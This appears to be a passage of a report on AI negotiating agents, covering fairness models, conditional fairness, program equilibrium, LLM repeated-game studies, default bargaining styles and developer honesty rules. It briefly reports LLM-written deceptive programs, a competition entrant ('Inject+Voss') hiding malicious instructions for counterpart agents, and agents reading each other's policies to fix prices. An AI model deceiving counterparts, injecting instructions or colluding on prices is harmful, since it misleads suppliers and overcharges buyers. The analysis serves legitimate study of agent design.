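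The Osaka experiment also couldn't test whether fair treatment by an agent earns its principal any loyalty, because the AI kept no memory between rounds and participants had no principal to return to. A firm could test this by having the same agent deal fairly with some suppliers and toughly with others, then inviting them all to quote again. The agent would deal with some suppliers in each group under the firm's name and with the rest through an anonymous purchasing service. If fair treatment brought suppliers back only when they knew the firm's name, the goodwill would belong to the firm rather than the service.

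### Printer paper and websites

The shop might use the same agent to buy printer paper and to hire a web designer, but a fair mandate would have very different results in the two markets. Dozens of sellers offer identical paper, the order form covers everything that matters, and the seller may not know who the buyer is. If the shop's agent pays more than the going price, the shop gets nothing in return for the extra money. A paper seller whose agent insists on an even split makes no sales. Sellers can't enforce fairness, however much they want it, though the shop owner can still choose to be generous.

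The website job leaves more room for fairness because no contract can fully describe good design, the designer knows who the client is, and the shop will need changes later. Fehr and Schmidt mention a similar case in a market for goods. Tickets for major American sports finals often sell for far less than fans would pay, perhaps because sellers expect to deal with the same fans for years and those fans care about fair prices.

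Repeat dealing doesn't protect fairness if the partner is easy to replace. Suppose squeezing the designer earns the shop 8 extra today but drives the designer away. If another designer is just as good and as cheap, the shop loses nothing on later jobs. If the next-best designer has costs of 70, the surplus falls to 30 and an even split earns the shop 15 instead of 20. It then loses 5 on each later job, so squeezing pays if there will be one more job but not if there will be two.

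AI agents could change several of these conditions. An agent that can request fifty quotes as easily as three gives every supplier more rivals, although Fischbacher and colleagues found that the first rival made the biggest difference. If agents trade through platforms that hide the principals' names, suppliers can't reward a fair buyer or avoid a ruthless one. But agents could keep better records than people do of who delivered good work and who asked to renegotiate, which would make lasting relationships possible in markets where buyers now forget their suppliers. The result will depend partly on what platforms let counterparts see, which a single shop owner writing a mandate can't control.

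## Can an agent be fair to the fair and tough with the tough?

A shop owner can't control what a trading platform shows to suppliers, but can decide how the shop's agent responds to each supplier. In the website example, a conditionally fair agent would gain 20 from a fair supplier and average 16 with a tough one, as long as it could tell them apart.

### How the agent would bargain

When it buys the website, the agent could follow four steps:

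1. Estimate the even split and offer it, here 80, on the condition that the offer lapses if the supplier responds with an extreme demand.
2. Classify the supplier from its reply. A supplier that asks for 84 and then 81 counts as fair, and one that asks for 100 and then 99 counts as tough.
3. With a tough supplier, withdraw the 80, go back to a low offer and concede little.
4. If the supplier begins to make real concessions, offer 80 again.

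The condition in the first step protects the agent from conceding too much. If the agent kept its offer of 80 open and matched the supplier's concessions one for one, they would meet at 90. The shop would gain 10, which is even less than the 12 a fair agent gets from a tough supplier. Even after the agent withdraws the offer, the supplier knows that the shop was willing to pay 80, so the average of 16 against tough suppliers is probably a little too high.

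The agent also has to decide which offers count as fair, and being too generous can backfire. In the model by Cimpeanu and Stewart, the artificial agents were likely to accept offers above a set level. When that level was a quarter of the money, people sometimes learned to satisfy the agents while refusing one another's offers. This did not happen when the level was half. The agents also made people fairer only if the agents' willingness to accept rose steeply around that level. A shop's agent that accepts 88 almost as readily as 80 gives suppliers little reason to ask for 80.

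### Returning kindness and unkindness

In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) modelled bargainers who will give up money to help someone who is being kind to them, and to hurt someone who is being unkind.

The model measures kindness by comparing what the other person gets with an equitable payoff. To find that payoff, Rabin looks at the deals that nobody could improve for one side without hurting the other, and takes the point halfway between the most and the least they would give the other person. Kindness is then

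(what the other person gets − their equitable payoff) / (the most − the least they could get)

If the supplier deals fairly, the shop's choice leaves it with either 20 or 12. The equitable payoff is 16, so fair dealing has a kindness of (20 − 16) / 8 = 0.5, and toughness has a kindness of −0.5. The two values come out the same if the supplier is tough. A person's utility is

money + kindness received × (1 + kindness shown)

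Rabin doesn't fix how much money is worth one unit of kindness. Suppose a gain of 20 is worth one unit to this owner. The table shows the owner's utility.

| Shop's agent | Supplier's agent is fair | Supplier's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 | 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.15 |
| Tough | 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.65 | 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 |

This owner wants the agent to be fair with fair suppliers and tough with tough ones, as the owner with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 did under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Being tough in return brings in 0.8 in money but is worth only 0.55 to the owner, because it doesn't fully make up for the bad treatment. Rabin also proves that an outcome in which one side is kind and the other unkind is never stable, so an agent that stays fair while a supplier is tough with it doesn't suit this owner.

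The two theories differ on large deals. If every sum in the example doubles, Rabin's owner gets 2.75 from dealing fairly with a fair supplier and 3.05 from being tough, so the owner does better by being tough. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, doubling the sums doesn't change which choice is better. Rabin thought it obvious that people are less willing to be fair when fairness costs them more, but acknowledged that there was little research on large stakes. The Indonesian ultimatum games, in which people behaved much as usual with three months' income at stake, are evidence somewhat against his view. Until better evidence exists, an owner who wants conditional fairness on a small order shouldn't assume that they would want it on the year's biggest contract.

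The theories also differ about motives. In Rabin's example, one player in a prisoner's dilemma is forced to cooperate, so the other feels no gratitude and always defects. An agent that sees only offers can't judge motives this way. It would give a supplier credit for quoting 80 on a platform that fixes the price at 80. It would also treat a demand for 88 as tough even if the supplier's costs made 88 the even split.

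### How much future business fairness needs

A purely selfish owner might also want a conditionally fair agent if the two sides expect to deal again. Suppose that each side responds to a single tough move by bargaining hard in every later deal. Let δ be the weight a principal puts on the next deal, which is the chance that it happens, reduced a little for the wait. Dealing fairly every time is worth 20 / (1 − δ). Taking 28 once and then averaging 16 is worth 28 + 16δ / (1 − δ). Fair dealing is at least as good when

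δ ≥ (28 − 20) / (28 − 16) = 2/3

If the only doubt is whether there will be another job, a weight of two thirds means the parties can expect three jobs, including the current one. A shop that orders stock every week easily meets this condition, but one that rebuilds its website every five years probably doesn't. The condition must hold for both sides, and the shop's agent may not know that the supplier is about to close.

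Owners who care somewhat about fairness need less future business. With β = 0.331, the average in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection of estimates, taking 28 from a fair supplier is worth only 22.7 to the owner. Because taking it is less tempting, the required weight on future business falls to about 0.40.

A rule that never forgives is harsh. The best-known alternative is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did last time. In the website example, tit for tat forgives too easily. Suppose a supplier takes 28 instead of 20 from an agent that plays tit for tat, then deals fairly in the next job while the agent is tough in return. The supplier gets 12 instead of 20 in that job and is then forgiven. It gains 8 now and loses 8 later, so any doubt that the later job will happen makes the cheating worthwhile.

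This happens because a fair agent and a tough one still share the full 40, so the two sides can take turns exploiting each other without reducing their combined total. In many versions of the prisoner's dilemma, taking turns reduces the total, and tit for tat deters cheating better. The shop could fix the problem by requiring two fair deals before it forgives. Cheating would then stop being profitable once the supplier's weight on the next deal reached two thirds, the same threshold as if the shop never forgave.

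### Misreading a supplier the shop will never meet again

In a single deal, no one has the prospect of future business as a reason to be honest, so the agent has to rely on its reading of the supplier. Suppose it misreads one supplier in ten, and suppliers bargain the same way however the agent treats them. The table shows what each policy is worth by the values of the owner with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6.

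| Supplier | Always fair | Always tough | Conditional, no errors | Conditional, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 20 | 18.4 | 20 | 19.84 |
| Tough | 4 | 16 | 16 | 14.8 |

The conditional agent with errors beats the always-tough agent if more than about 45% of suppliers are fair, and beats the always-fair agent unless more than about 98% are. If 80% are fair, it is worth 18.8 on average, compared with 17.9 for the always-tough agent and 16.8 for the always-fair one. So the conditional agent can be useful even if it sometimes misjudges suppliers, as long as fair suppliers are reasonably common.

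The 10% error rate is only an assumption, and the result depends on it. At a 20% error rate, the conditional agent would do better than a constantly tough one only if at least 65% of suppliers were fair. For an owner who cares only about money and will never meet the supplier again, constant toughness is better whatever the error rate.

This owner also loses much more when the agent treats a tough supplier as fair (12) than when it treats a fair supplier as tough (1.6). An agent that followed the owner's values exactly would therefore deal fairly only if it was at least 88% sure that the supplier was fair. Many fair suppliers would leave it less sure than that, and each of them would lose 8 because of the owner's caution. An owner who gives an agent a fair-minded mandate may not expect it to be so suspicious.

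If treating a fair supplier fairly also earns goodwill worth 10 in future business, the agent needs to be only about 51% sure that the supplier is fair. An agent without information about future business will therefore be more suspicious than its owner should want.

### One mistake between two fair agents

The calculation for single deals assumed that suppliers don't react to the agent. If the supplier's agent is also conditionally fair, one misreading can make both agents tough. The shop's agent mistakes a slow concession for toughness and stops conceding. The supplier's agent then classifies the shop as tough and stops conceding too. Each agent now has good evidence that the other is tough, although both started out aiming for an even split.

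If neither agent ever forgives, each averages 16 per deal after the first mistake instead of 20. If each agent misreads the other in 10% of deals, the chance that at least one makes a mistake in a given deal is 19%, so fair dealing would last about five deals on average. A mistake is almost certain eventually in a long relationship, which is also where fairness is easiest to sustain.

Under tit for tat, one mistake leads the two agents to take turns being tough, so the shop gains 28 in one deal, 12 in the next, and so on. Its average gain is 20, the same as if both agents were always fair. But the owner with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, judging each deal separately, values these results at 18.4 and 4. That averages 11.2, well below the 16 the owner would get if both agents were always tough. An owner who looked at the relationship as a whole might mind less, because the inequalities cancel out.

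Forgiveness can end both patterns. Suppose both agents bargain hard for three deals after a tough move and then return to fairness. After a mistake, each side loses 4 in each of those three deals and nothing afterward. But deliberate cheating by a supplier also brings only three tough deals, so the threat deters only suppliers whose weight on the next deal is at least about 0.81, instead of two thirds. With five tough deals, the minimum weight would fall to about 0.71.

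Forgiveness also leaves the shop worse off with suppliers that are simply tough. With three tough deals followed by a fair one, the agent gains 12 instead of 16 in every fourth deal, an average loss of 1 per deal. It could avoid some of this loss by asking about a suspicious offer before reacting. A supplier with high costs could explain them and perhaps show an invoice, though a tough supplier could also invent an explanation.

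### Unfair deals that look even

A counterpart can exploit an agent that is fair only to fair counterparts by pretending to be one. Tone is a poor guide to whether a counterpart is fair, as "Therapist 2.0" showed in the MIT competition. Offers can also mislead when a deal covers several issues.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), describe two people dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at 5 dollars. The woman values apples at 10 dollars each and doesn't want the oranges. If both were honest about their preferences, he would get all the oranges and one apple, she would get two apples, and each share would be worth 20 dollars to its owner. But if the woman claims to like all fruit equally, she can propose taking the apples and leaving him the oranges. The man then gets 15 dollars' worth and thinks she has the same, but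 her share is worth 30 dollars to her.

In a fixed-pie lie, a negotiator pretends to want exactly what the other side wants, in the same order, so that the two sides seem to be in direct conflict. People tend to believe the lie because they often already assume such a conflict. Gratch and colleagues simulated all 14,400 combinations of preferences over five issues. A liar who already knew the other side's preferences never did worse than an honest negotiator. A liar who had to learn them during the talks sometimes did worse, because an early lie could rule out a better one later.

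They also showed 75 people on Mechanical Turk an imagined negotiation that ended in the same offer in every version. When the counterpart had told the fixed-pie lie, 88% accepted the offer. When it had been honest about its preferences, which let people see how much it would gain, 58% did. People also rated the liar's offer as fairer (3.73 versus 2.81 on a five-point scale). The groups were small and nobody had real money at stake, but the gap suggests a worrying incentive for a counterpart that wants an unequal deal to hide the inequality.

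An agent that classifies suppliers by their offers would probably make the same mistake. A web designer who doesn't mind a tight deadline could pretend it was a great burden, then "concede" the deadline in return for a higher price. The designer would look to the agent like a fair supplier trading one concession for another.

Gratch and colleagues suggest offering the reverse of the proposed deal as a test. If the woman really liked all fruit equally, she would be just as happy with the oranges. The shop's agent could likewise offer a relaxed deadline and reduce the price by the amount the designer had asked for the rush. An honest designer should find the two deals about equally good, and one who had exaggerated the burden would prefer the rush. The test isn't conclusive, because a designer might refuse for an unrelated reason, such as another client's job.

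### Proving the policy in advance

Agents would misread each other less if each could show how it was going to bargain before the talks began. Computer programs can sometimes do this, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each give a program to a shared computer. Each program can compare its own text with the other's before it chooses a move. In the website example, the shop and the supplier could both submit this program:

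If the other program is identical to this one, deal fairly. Otherwise, be tough.

Each side then gains 20. A principal who submits anything else meets a tough program and averages at most 16, so neither principal has a reason to switch. The arrangement works in a single deal between strangers who have no future business together and no preference for fairness.

However, it doesn't favor fair outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the amount the others can't stop that player from getting. In the example, that minimum is 16. So the two sides could also submit programs that make the shop's agent tough half the time and the supplier's always fair. The shop would average 24 and the supplier 16, and neither could gain by changing its program. A shop with more bargaining power might insist on those terms.

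Requiring identical text is also impractical, since one extra space would make two fair programs be tough with each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to the other program's behavior instead of its text. It cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one simulated copy happens to cooperate outright. Every copy above it then cooperates too. A program that is always tough gets a tough response 95% of the time and averages 16.6, less than the 20 it could get by cooperating.

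Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat and proves that programs built this way inherit properties of the strategy they are based on. In the website example, the program also inherits some of tit for tat's leniency. A program that was tough about one time in 19 would earn only about 0.01 more than 20. The two sides can also use different designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that four quite different programs, including Oesterheld's, all cooperate with one another in the prisoner's dilemma.

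Agents built on language models are much harder to inspect. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers that providers often keep secret, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers how a model will bargain. The supplier would also need proof that the agent it inspected was the one it would bargain with. The full mandate also includes the shop's limit of 100, which the shop needs to keep secret.

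"Deal fairly" is also harder to specify than "cooperate". In the theory, cooperation is a move that both programs recognize, but the shop and the supplier would have to agree on what counts as an even split, which depends on costs and values that each wants to hide. A trusted third party could collect this information and compute the price, but that would leave the agents little to negotiate.

More realistically, an auditor or platform could certify that an agent follows a conditional policy without publishing the agent's mandate. The supplier's agent would then form a belief about the shop's agent instead of reading its code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) develops a theory for this case, which it calls partial transparency. How well certification works would depend on how much suppliers trusted the certificate.

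Readable policies could also hurt the buyers they are meant to reassure. If three web designers' agents can read one another's policies, each can promise not to undercut the others as long as they don't undercut it. That would protect the designers from the price war described for competing bidders, but it would be price-fixing at the shop's expense.

Language models can already take part in such games by writing the programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify other programs' strategies, and studied the programs that the models wrote for repeated games. Some of these programs cooperated, some maximized their own payoff, and others were deceptive. A principal who shows a counterpart the code can therefore still be hiding something in it.

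### How language models respond to a bad turn

A language model told to be "fair to the fair and tough with the tough" may not treat its counterparts that way. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), five models played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing.

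One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round but never again after that defection. Changing the wording, the cover story or the order of the options made little difference. GPT-4 defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, so its behavior didn't come from misunderstanding its opponent.

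Defecting earned GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8 because the scripted counterpart kept cooperating. Theory also predicts that a selfish player will defect in a game with a known last round. But if the counterpart had responded by defecting too, both would have got 5. GPT-4 behaved more like the rule that never forgives than like a conditionally fair agent, which would be fair again once its counterpart was.

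GPT-4 also didn't change its behavior when Akata and colleagues varied the chance that the game would continue, whereas people often cooperate more when they are likely to deal with each other again. An agent like this would treat a supplier it buys from every week no better than a stranger, even though fair dealing is far more valuable with the regular supplier under the two-thirds condition.

When the prompt added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection, as people do in similar experiments. So an owner may be able to make an agent more forgiving by adding one sentence to its mandate, such as "a tough offer may be a misunderstanding, so give the supplier a second chance". In games with 195 people, the researchers also had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This slightly increased mutual cooperation in the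 prisoner's dilemma but made no detectable difference to people's scores.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and somewhat newer models behave differently. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma went on. It also found that, in some pairings, GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese, so a shop's agent might treat suppliers differently only because of the language they write in. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) found that repeating a game between users, developers and regulators changed GPT-4o's play more than Mistral Large's.

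All of these games leave out the hardest part of the procedure, which is working out from a few prices whether a supplier is being tough or has high costs. In the games, a player can see at once whether the other side cooperated. The tests therefore show how models respond to treatment they can recognize, but not how often a buyer's agent would misread a supplier. A firm could measure that by having its agent bargain with scripted suppliers whose costs and style the firm already knows.

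Whoever deploys such an agent might have to test it again whenever they change models. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different providers and generations have become alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. The same instruction to be fair to the fair and tough with the tough could therefore produce a forgiving agent on one model and an unforgiving one on the next.

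## How much do default styles and toughness settings matter?

Many owners will never write an instruction as precise as "fair to the fair and tough with the tough". They will just ask for a good price, and the agent will bargain in its default style. The provider will then have largely decided how hard the agent presses a supplier, and the owner may not know there was a choice.

### People, models and programs in one trading game

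*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. Everyone knows a green chip is worth 50 cents, but each player has private values for the other colors, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. Each player gets three turns to propose a swap, such as six red chips for eight green ones. If both of the others accept, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade. Both sides can gain when a player who values a blue chip at 20 cents trades it for a green chip from a player who values the blue chip at 90 cents.

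The researchers recruited 216 people, paid them according to how much their chips gained in value, and recorded 144 games. They then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from May 2024, and to Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that estimates what chips are worth to the other players, updates the estimates after each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade it expects to gain the most from.

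The prompts told the language models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss, but didn't tell them how to bargain. An agent whose owner asks only for a good price is in a similar position. The table shows averages for the version with three colors.

| Players | Group's gains as a share of the maximum | Proposer's gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
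|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People tended to swap chips one for one, which the researchers interpret as a fairness norm. The language models gave away more chips than they asked for. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave. Other players often refused these trades, but the Bayesian agents' groups still earned the most.

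Every group contained only one kind of player, so this doesn't show that aggressive agents take money from fair ones. The 80% means that Bayesian agents found more of the possible gains when they traded with one another. But in the simplest version, with two colors, they reached 74% and people 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.65).

The Bayesian agents demanded a lot when they made proposals, but as responders they accepted any offer that left them even slightly better off. If they had also refused modest gains, many of their trades might have failed.

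The language models' concessions may also have been partly mistakes. In the two-color version, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents on the proposals that others accepted, although its prompt forbade losses. The researchers suggest that the models learned from cooperative conversations or learned to avoid unequal outcomes, but they say the causes remain unclear. The number of chips is also an imperfect measure of generosity, since giving two low-value chips for one valuable chip can be a good trade.

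Whatever its cause, a habit of conceding costs the principal money, and some of that loss comes later. A player who swaps nine red chips for nine blue ones may be unable to take the next offer of ten for ten. The researchers found that the language models often accepted trades that left them unable to make better ones. In the website example, an agent that signs with the first designer who says yes would have the same problem.

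Extra prompting barely changed the results. Asking the models to draft three trades and pick the best raised GPT-4o's share only from 62% to 64%. The choice of model affected style more. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered exactly one chip for another in about 90% of their proposals.

These results are too old to describe the defaults of current models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its o3 model made extreme opening offers in one of the bilateral trade experiments. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent without instructions will bargain softly.

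### Could extractive agents make people less fair?

The people in the chip game were strangers with almost no reason to worry about their reputations, but they still made balanced offers. The researchers think the players may have expected others to value fairness too. If people learn that AI agents concede easily, they may start to bargain harder. If they keep meeting agents that take as much as they can, their own fairness norms may break down, and bargaining may become more hostile for everyone.

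The experiment didn't test either possibility, because no person played against an agent. The experiment by Mell and colleagues supports the worry only weakly, and it measured attitudes after a single negotiation.

It is also unclear how much people made balanced offers out of a concern for fairness. When participants described their strategies, 112 responses mentioned maximizing profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. The researchers suggest that people may also have made one-for-one swaps to save mental effort. People who swap evenly as a rule of thumb might stop soon after it starts losing them money, whereas people who care about the other side might continue for longer.

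If the worry is right, a tough default harms people who never chose it. The first owners to use the tough agent get better prices immediately. Later, suppliers who have learned to expect ruthless agents bargain hard with every shop, including those whose agents are fair.

### What can a user set?

ChatGPT users can already choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. These settings concern how ChatGPT talks to its own user. A shop owner who turns up the warmth will get a friendlier assistant, but shouldn't expect it to leave more of the surplus to a supplier when bargaining.

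A company that builds a product on Claude has more control over Claude's style than the person who uses the product. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have, calls such companies operators. Operators can change Claude's defaults within Anthropic's policies, and can let users adjust them further or prevent users from doing so. Anthropic also tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions. A shop owner who rents a negotiating service built on Claude might therefore get an agent whose bargaining style comes from a prompt the owner can't read or change.

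ChatGPT and Claude don't represent the whole market, and a specialist negotiating product may give its users more say over its style. It could ask them what style they want before it starts trading, as Claude did with each employee in Project Deal.

Even when users can see a setting, its effect can change without their doing anything. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster answers. It also shortened the longer Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. OpenAI didn't report whether either change affected bargaining, but an owner who kept the same mandate throughout would have ended up using a different agent.

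These changes matter more when an agent can spend money. OpenAI has an agent called a dot that can pay at checkout with a card the user has added, though some websites may not support purchases by agents.

### What do the developers' rules allow?

A provider's rules limit how far anyone can toughen an agent. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. The constitution gives the example of Claude bargaining for one person against another person's AI agent, which may also be Claude.

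Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", which includes the supplier. Anthropic also rules out misleading hints and selective emphasis. But Claude may withhold information, so the shop's agent doesn't have to reveal that the work is worth 100.

Under these rules, the agent could open at 65 and concede slowly, because an offer isn't a claim about the shop's limit. It couldn't say "we can't pay more than 70", or falsely claim or hint that a rival had offered to do the work for 70. It could still take 28 of the 40 if the supplier agreed, since being considerate doesn't mean bargaining on the supplier's behalf.

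Some ordinary bargaining phrases are harder to classify. Anthropic makes an exception for statements that both sides know aren't sincere, such as lines in a role-play. Experienced negotiators may assume "this is my final offer" isn't sincere, but a designer on their first job might believe it. An agent that can't tell which kind of supplier it faces should avoid the phrase unless it's true.

The honesty rules also apply only to what Claude itself asserts. If a shop owner asks Claude for help with a bluff that the owner will send, Anthropic wants Claude to decide whether to help by considering the harm the bluff might do. Two products built on the same model could therefore treat the same bluff differently, depending on whether the agent or the owner sends it.

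Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous, and allows it to be suspicious of adversarial ones. This resembles the conditionally fair agent, but it concerns manners and trust rather than how the surplus is divided.

In its September 2025 principles for agents, OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope. The agent may take only the actions and incur only the costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. A damaged relationship with a supplier can be hard to repair, so on a broad reading the agent should warn its owner before issuing an ultimatum. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists the risk that a third party will mislead the assistant, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a website. "Inject+Voss" used a similar trick on its counterparts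 in the MIT competition.

The Model Spec separates rules that nobody can override in a conversation from defaults that developers or users can change. This distinction matters a great deal for bargaining because, if honesty towards the counterpart is only a default, an operator could switch it off in response to a competitor's lower prices.

Published rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always act as the constitution describes, and the constitution doesn't fully cover models the company builds for specialized uses.

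### Five choices on one slider

A provider might want to give owners a single slider marked "aggressiveness". That slider would have to combine at least five choices: how extreme the opening demand is, how fast the agent concedes, when it walks away, how it talks and whether it tells the truth.

Suppose the shop owner has α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, and gained only 12 because the agent opened at 76 and split the difference. The table compares what this owner wants with what a higher setting might bring.

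| Part of the style | What the owner wants | What a higher setting brings |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand | An offer of 60 instead of 76 | A lower offer |
| Concessions | Slower with tough suppliers | Slower with every supplier |
| Walking away | When the price stays above 90 | Sooner, whatever the split |
| Tone | Friendly | Colder |
| Honesty | No lies | More bluffing |

The owner's limit is 90 because they dislike gaining less than the supplier. At that price the shop gains 10 and the supplier 30, which this owner values at 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, the same as no deal. The agent would need an estimate of the supplier's costs to apply this limit, but a slider doesn't even let the owner express it.

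Only the change in the first row is exactly what the owner wanted. To get a better opening offer, they also have to accept a colder tone and more bluffing. The mandate then no longer includes their wish for honest dealing, although they never decided to give it up. Anyone who later reads that the owner moved the slider from 4 to 7 can't tell which of the five changes the owner wanted.

If each of the five parts of a style had only three levels, there would be 3⁵ = 243 possible styles. A slider with three positions offers three of them, and the provider decides which.

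The different parts of toughness often don't go together. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot but accepted almost anything, and Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly as a seller but still closed most of its deals. In the experiment by Mell and colleagues, people's willingness to deceive shifted without any detectable shift in their support for tough bargaining. A slider that ties lying to low opening offers would misrepresent an owner who wants only one of them.

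Trial and error may not help the owner find the right slider position. Moving from 3 to 5 may improve prices through a better opening offer, while moving from 5 to 8 may lose deals because the agent becomes rude. The owner would see savings rise and then fall without learning which part of the agent's behavior caused either change. If the slider only adds a word such as "aggressive" to the prompt, it may not do much, since aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on prices in Project Deal.

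Few people will set five controls before they buy one website, and Imas, Lee and Misra's work on machine fluency suggests that some owners would set them badly. These are reasons to offer the slider, but a product can be simple without tying the five parts together. It could ask the owner about the opening offer and the walk-away price, use sensible defaults for concessions and tone, and leave honesty out of the adjustable settings.

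### Separate settings for warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a design with two settings instead of one. They borrow the interpersonal circumplex, psychologists' map of how people behave towards each other. Its axes are warmth and dominance, which also featured in the analysis of the MIT competition.

Researchers could give an agent a target from 0 to 100 on each axis and then check its behavior with questionnaires, human ratings or an analysis of its messages. The shop's agent might have a warmth of 80 and a dominance of 60, so it is friendly to the designer while pressing for a better price. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that many negotiation theories recommend being high on both, but that people find this hard to sustain.

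In that competition, Vaccaro and colleagues linked warmth to more agreements and dominance to claiming more value in completed deals, but found no significant effect of dominance on the other outcomes. This supports treating warmth and dominance as separate settings. An owner who lost money with a warm agent could therefore try making it more dominant before making it less warm.

The best combination probably depends on the negotiation. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one experiment in which warm messages led to worse economic results when the parties were dividing a fixed amount, and another in which displays of positive emotion helped close deals. They also cite Sinaceur and Tiedens, who found that anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives. Vaccaro and Curhan want to map how every combination affects the value an agent claims, the value both sides create, and how the counterpart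 feels, rather than look for one best setting.

Owners could then choose a weight for each of those outcomes and let the provider find the settings. The savings report, by comparison, counts only the value the agent claims.

Vaccaro and Curhan present no new data for the proposal, and they note that a move from 60 to 70 in warmth may not change behavior as much as a move from 70 to 80. They also note that the same numbers may produce different behavior in another negotiation or on another model. An owner who copies "80 and 60" to a new provider may therefore get an agent that behaves differently.

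A more serious limit for a principal who wants a fair deal is that neither axis measures how the agent divides the surplus. "Therapist 2.0" was warm and also tried to extract everything it could. The axes don't measure honesty either. Vaccaro and Curhan leave open whether Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, is just high dominance with low warmth or something the two axes don't capture. The shop owner would still need to set a target for the split and a rule against lying.

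An owner who wants to be fair only to fair suppliers needs an agent that responds to how each supplier behaves, and the two settings don't provide that either. Vaccaro and Curhan value AI agents for experiments partly because the agents can stay warm with a hostile counterpart. They also propose testing agents that start warm and become dominant at a set point, and they cite research in which negotiators who switched from positive to negative emotion won larger concessions than those who were negative throughout. An agent that made this switch with every supplier would be using warmth as a tactic, and a supplier who noticed would have little reason to feel goodwill.

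### Do people leave the default alone?

In other areas, such as workplace pensions, people often keep the setting they start with even when they could easily change it. *Choose Your Agent* suggests the same may be true of bargaining, since people kept most first drafts of an offer, whether they or the AI had written them. Some probably kept a draft because they thought it was good, so inertia explains only part of this.

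People tend to keep a default because they don't think about it, because changing it takes effort, or because they take it as the provider's advice. Losing money on a bad deal makes a user think about the setting and gives them a reason to doubt the advice, which leaves only the effort. If changing the setting takes one movement of a slider, the user probably won't keep the default for long.

But the loss can have this effect only if the owner notices it, and the employees in Project Deal mostly didn't. The experiments on retuning can't show how many owners would go to the settings unprompted, because Terrucha and colleagues invited people to reprogram their agents, and Mell and colleagues gave people the inventory a second time.

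Owners may also be less likely to keep a fair default than a tough one. An owner who gains 12 with a fair agent has a reason to check the settings. An owner who gains 28 with a tough agent has less reason to, even though the agent may be treating suppliers in a way the owner would dislike. Suppose everyone starts with a fair default, a tenth of the owners who still have it switch to a tough one each year after a bad deal, and nobody switches back. After five years, 59% would still have the fair default (0.9⁵). These rates are invented, but the share would keep falling as long as some owners switched to tough defaults and none switched back.

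### A default that lets fair agents meet

A fair agent does well only if it meets other fair agents. An individual owner can't ensure that, but a fair default shared by many people could. Whether the default lasts depends on how agents using it respond to tough counterparts.

When the default agent is always fair, a selfish owner gains more by switching to a tough agent as more people use the default. With the payoffs in the website example, the gain is 4 when nobody else uses the default and 8 when everyone else does.

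If the default is conditionally fair, a selfish owner may do better by keeping it. Suppose each agent misreads its counterpart in one deal in ten and otherwise matches the other's behavior within the same deal. The table shows the shop's average gain.

| Shop's agent | Supplier's agent has the default | Supplier's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.96 | 15.60 |
| Tough | 17.20 | 16.00 |

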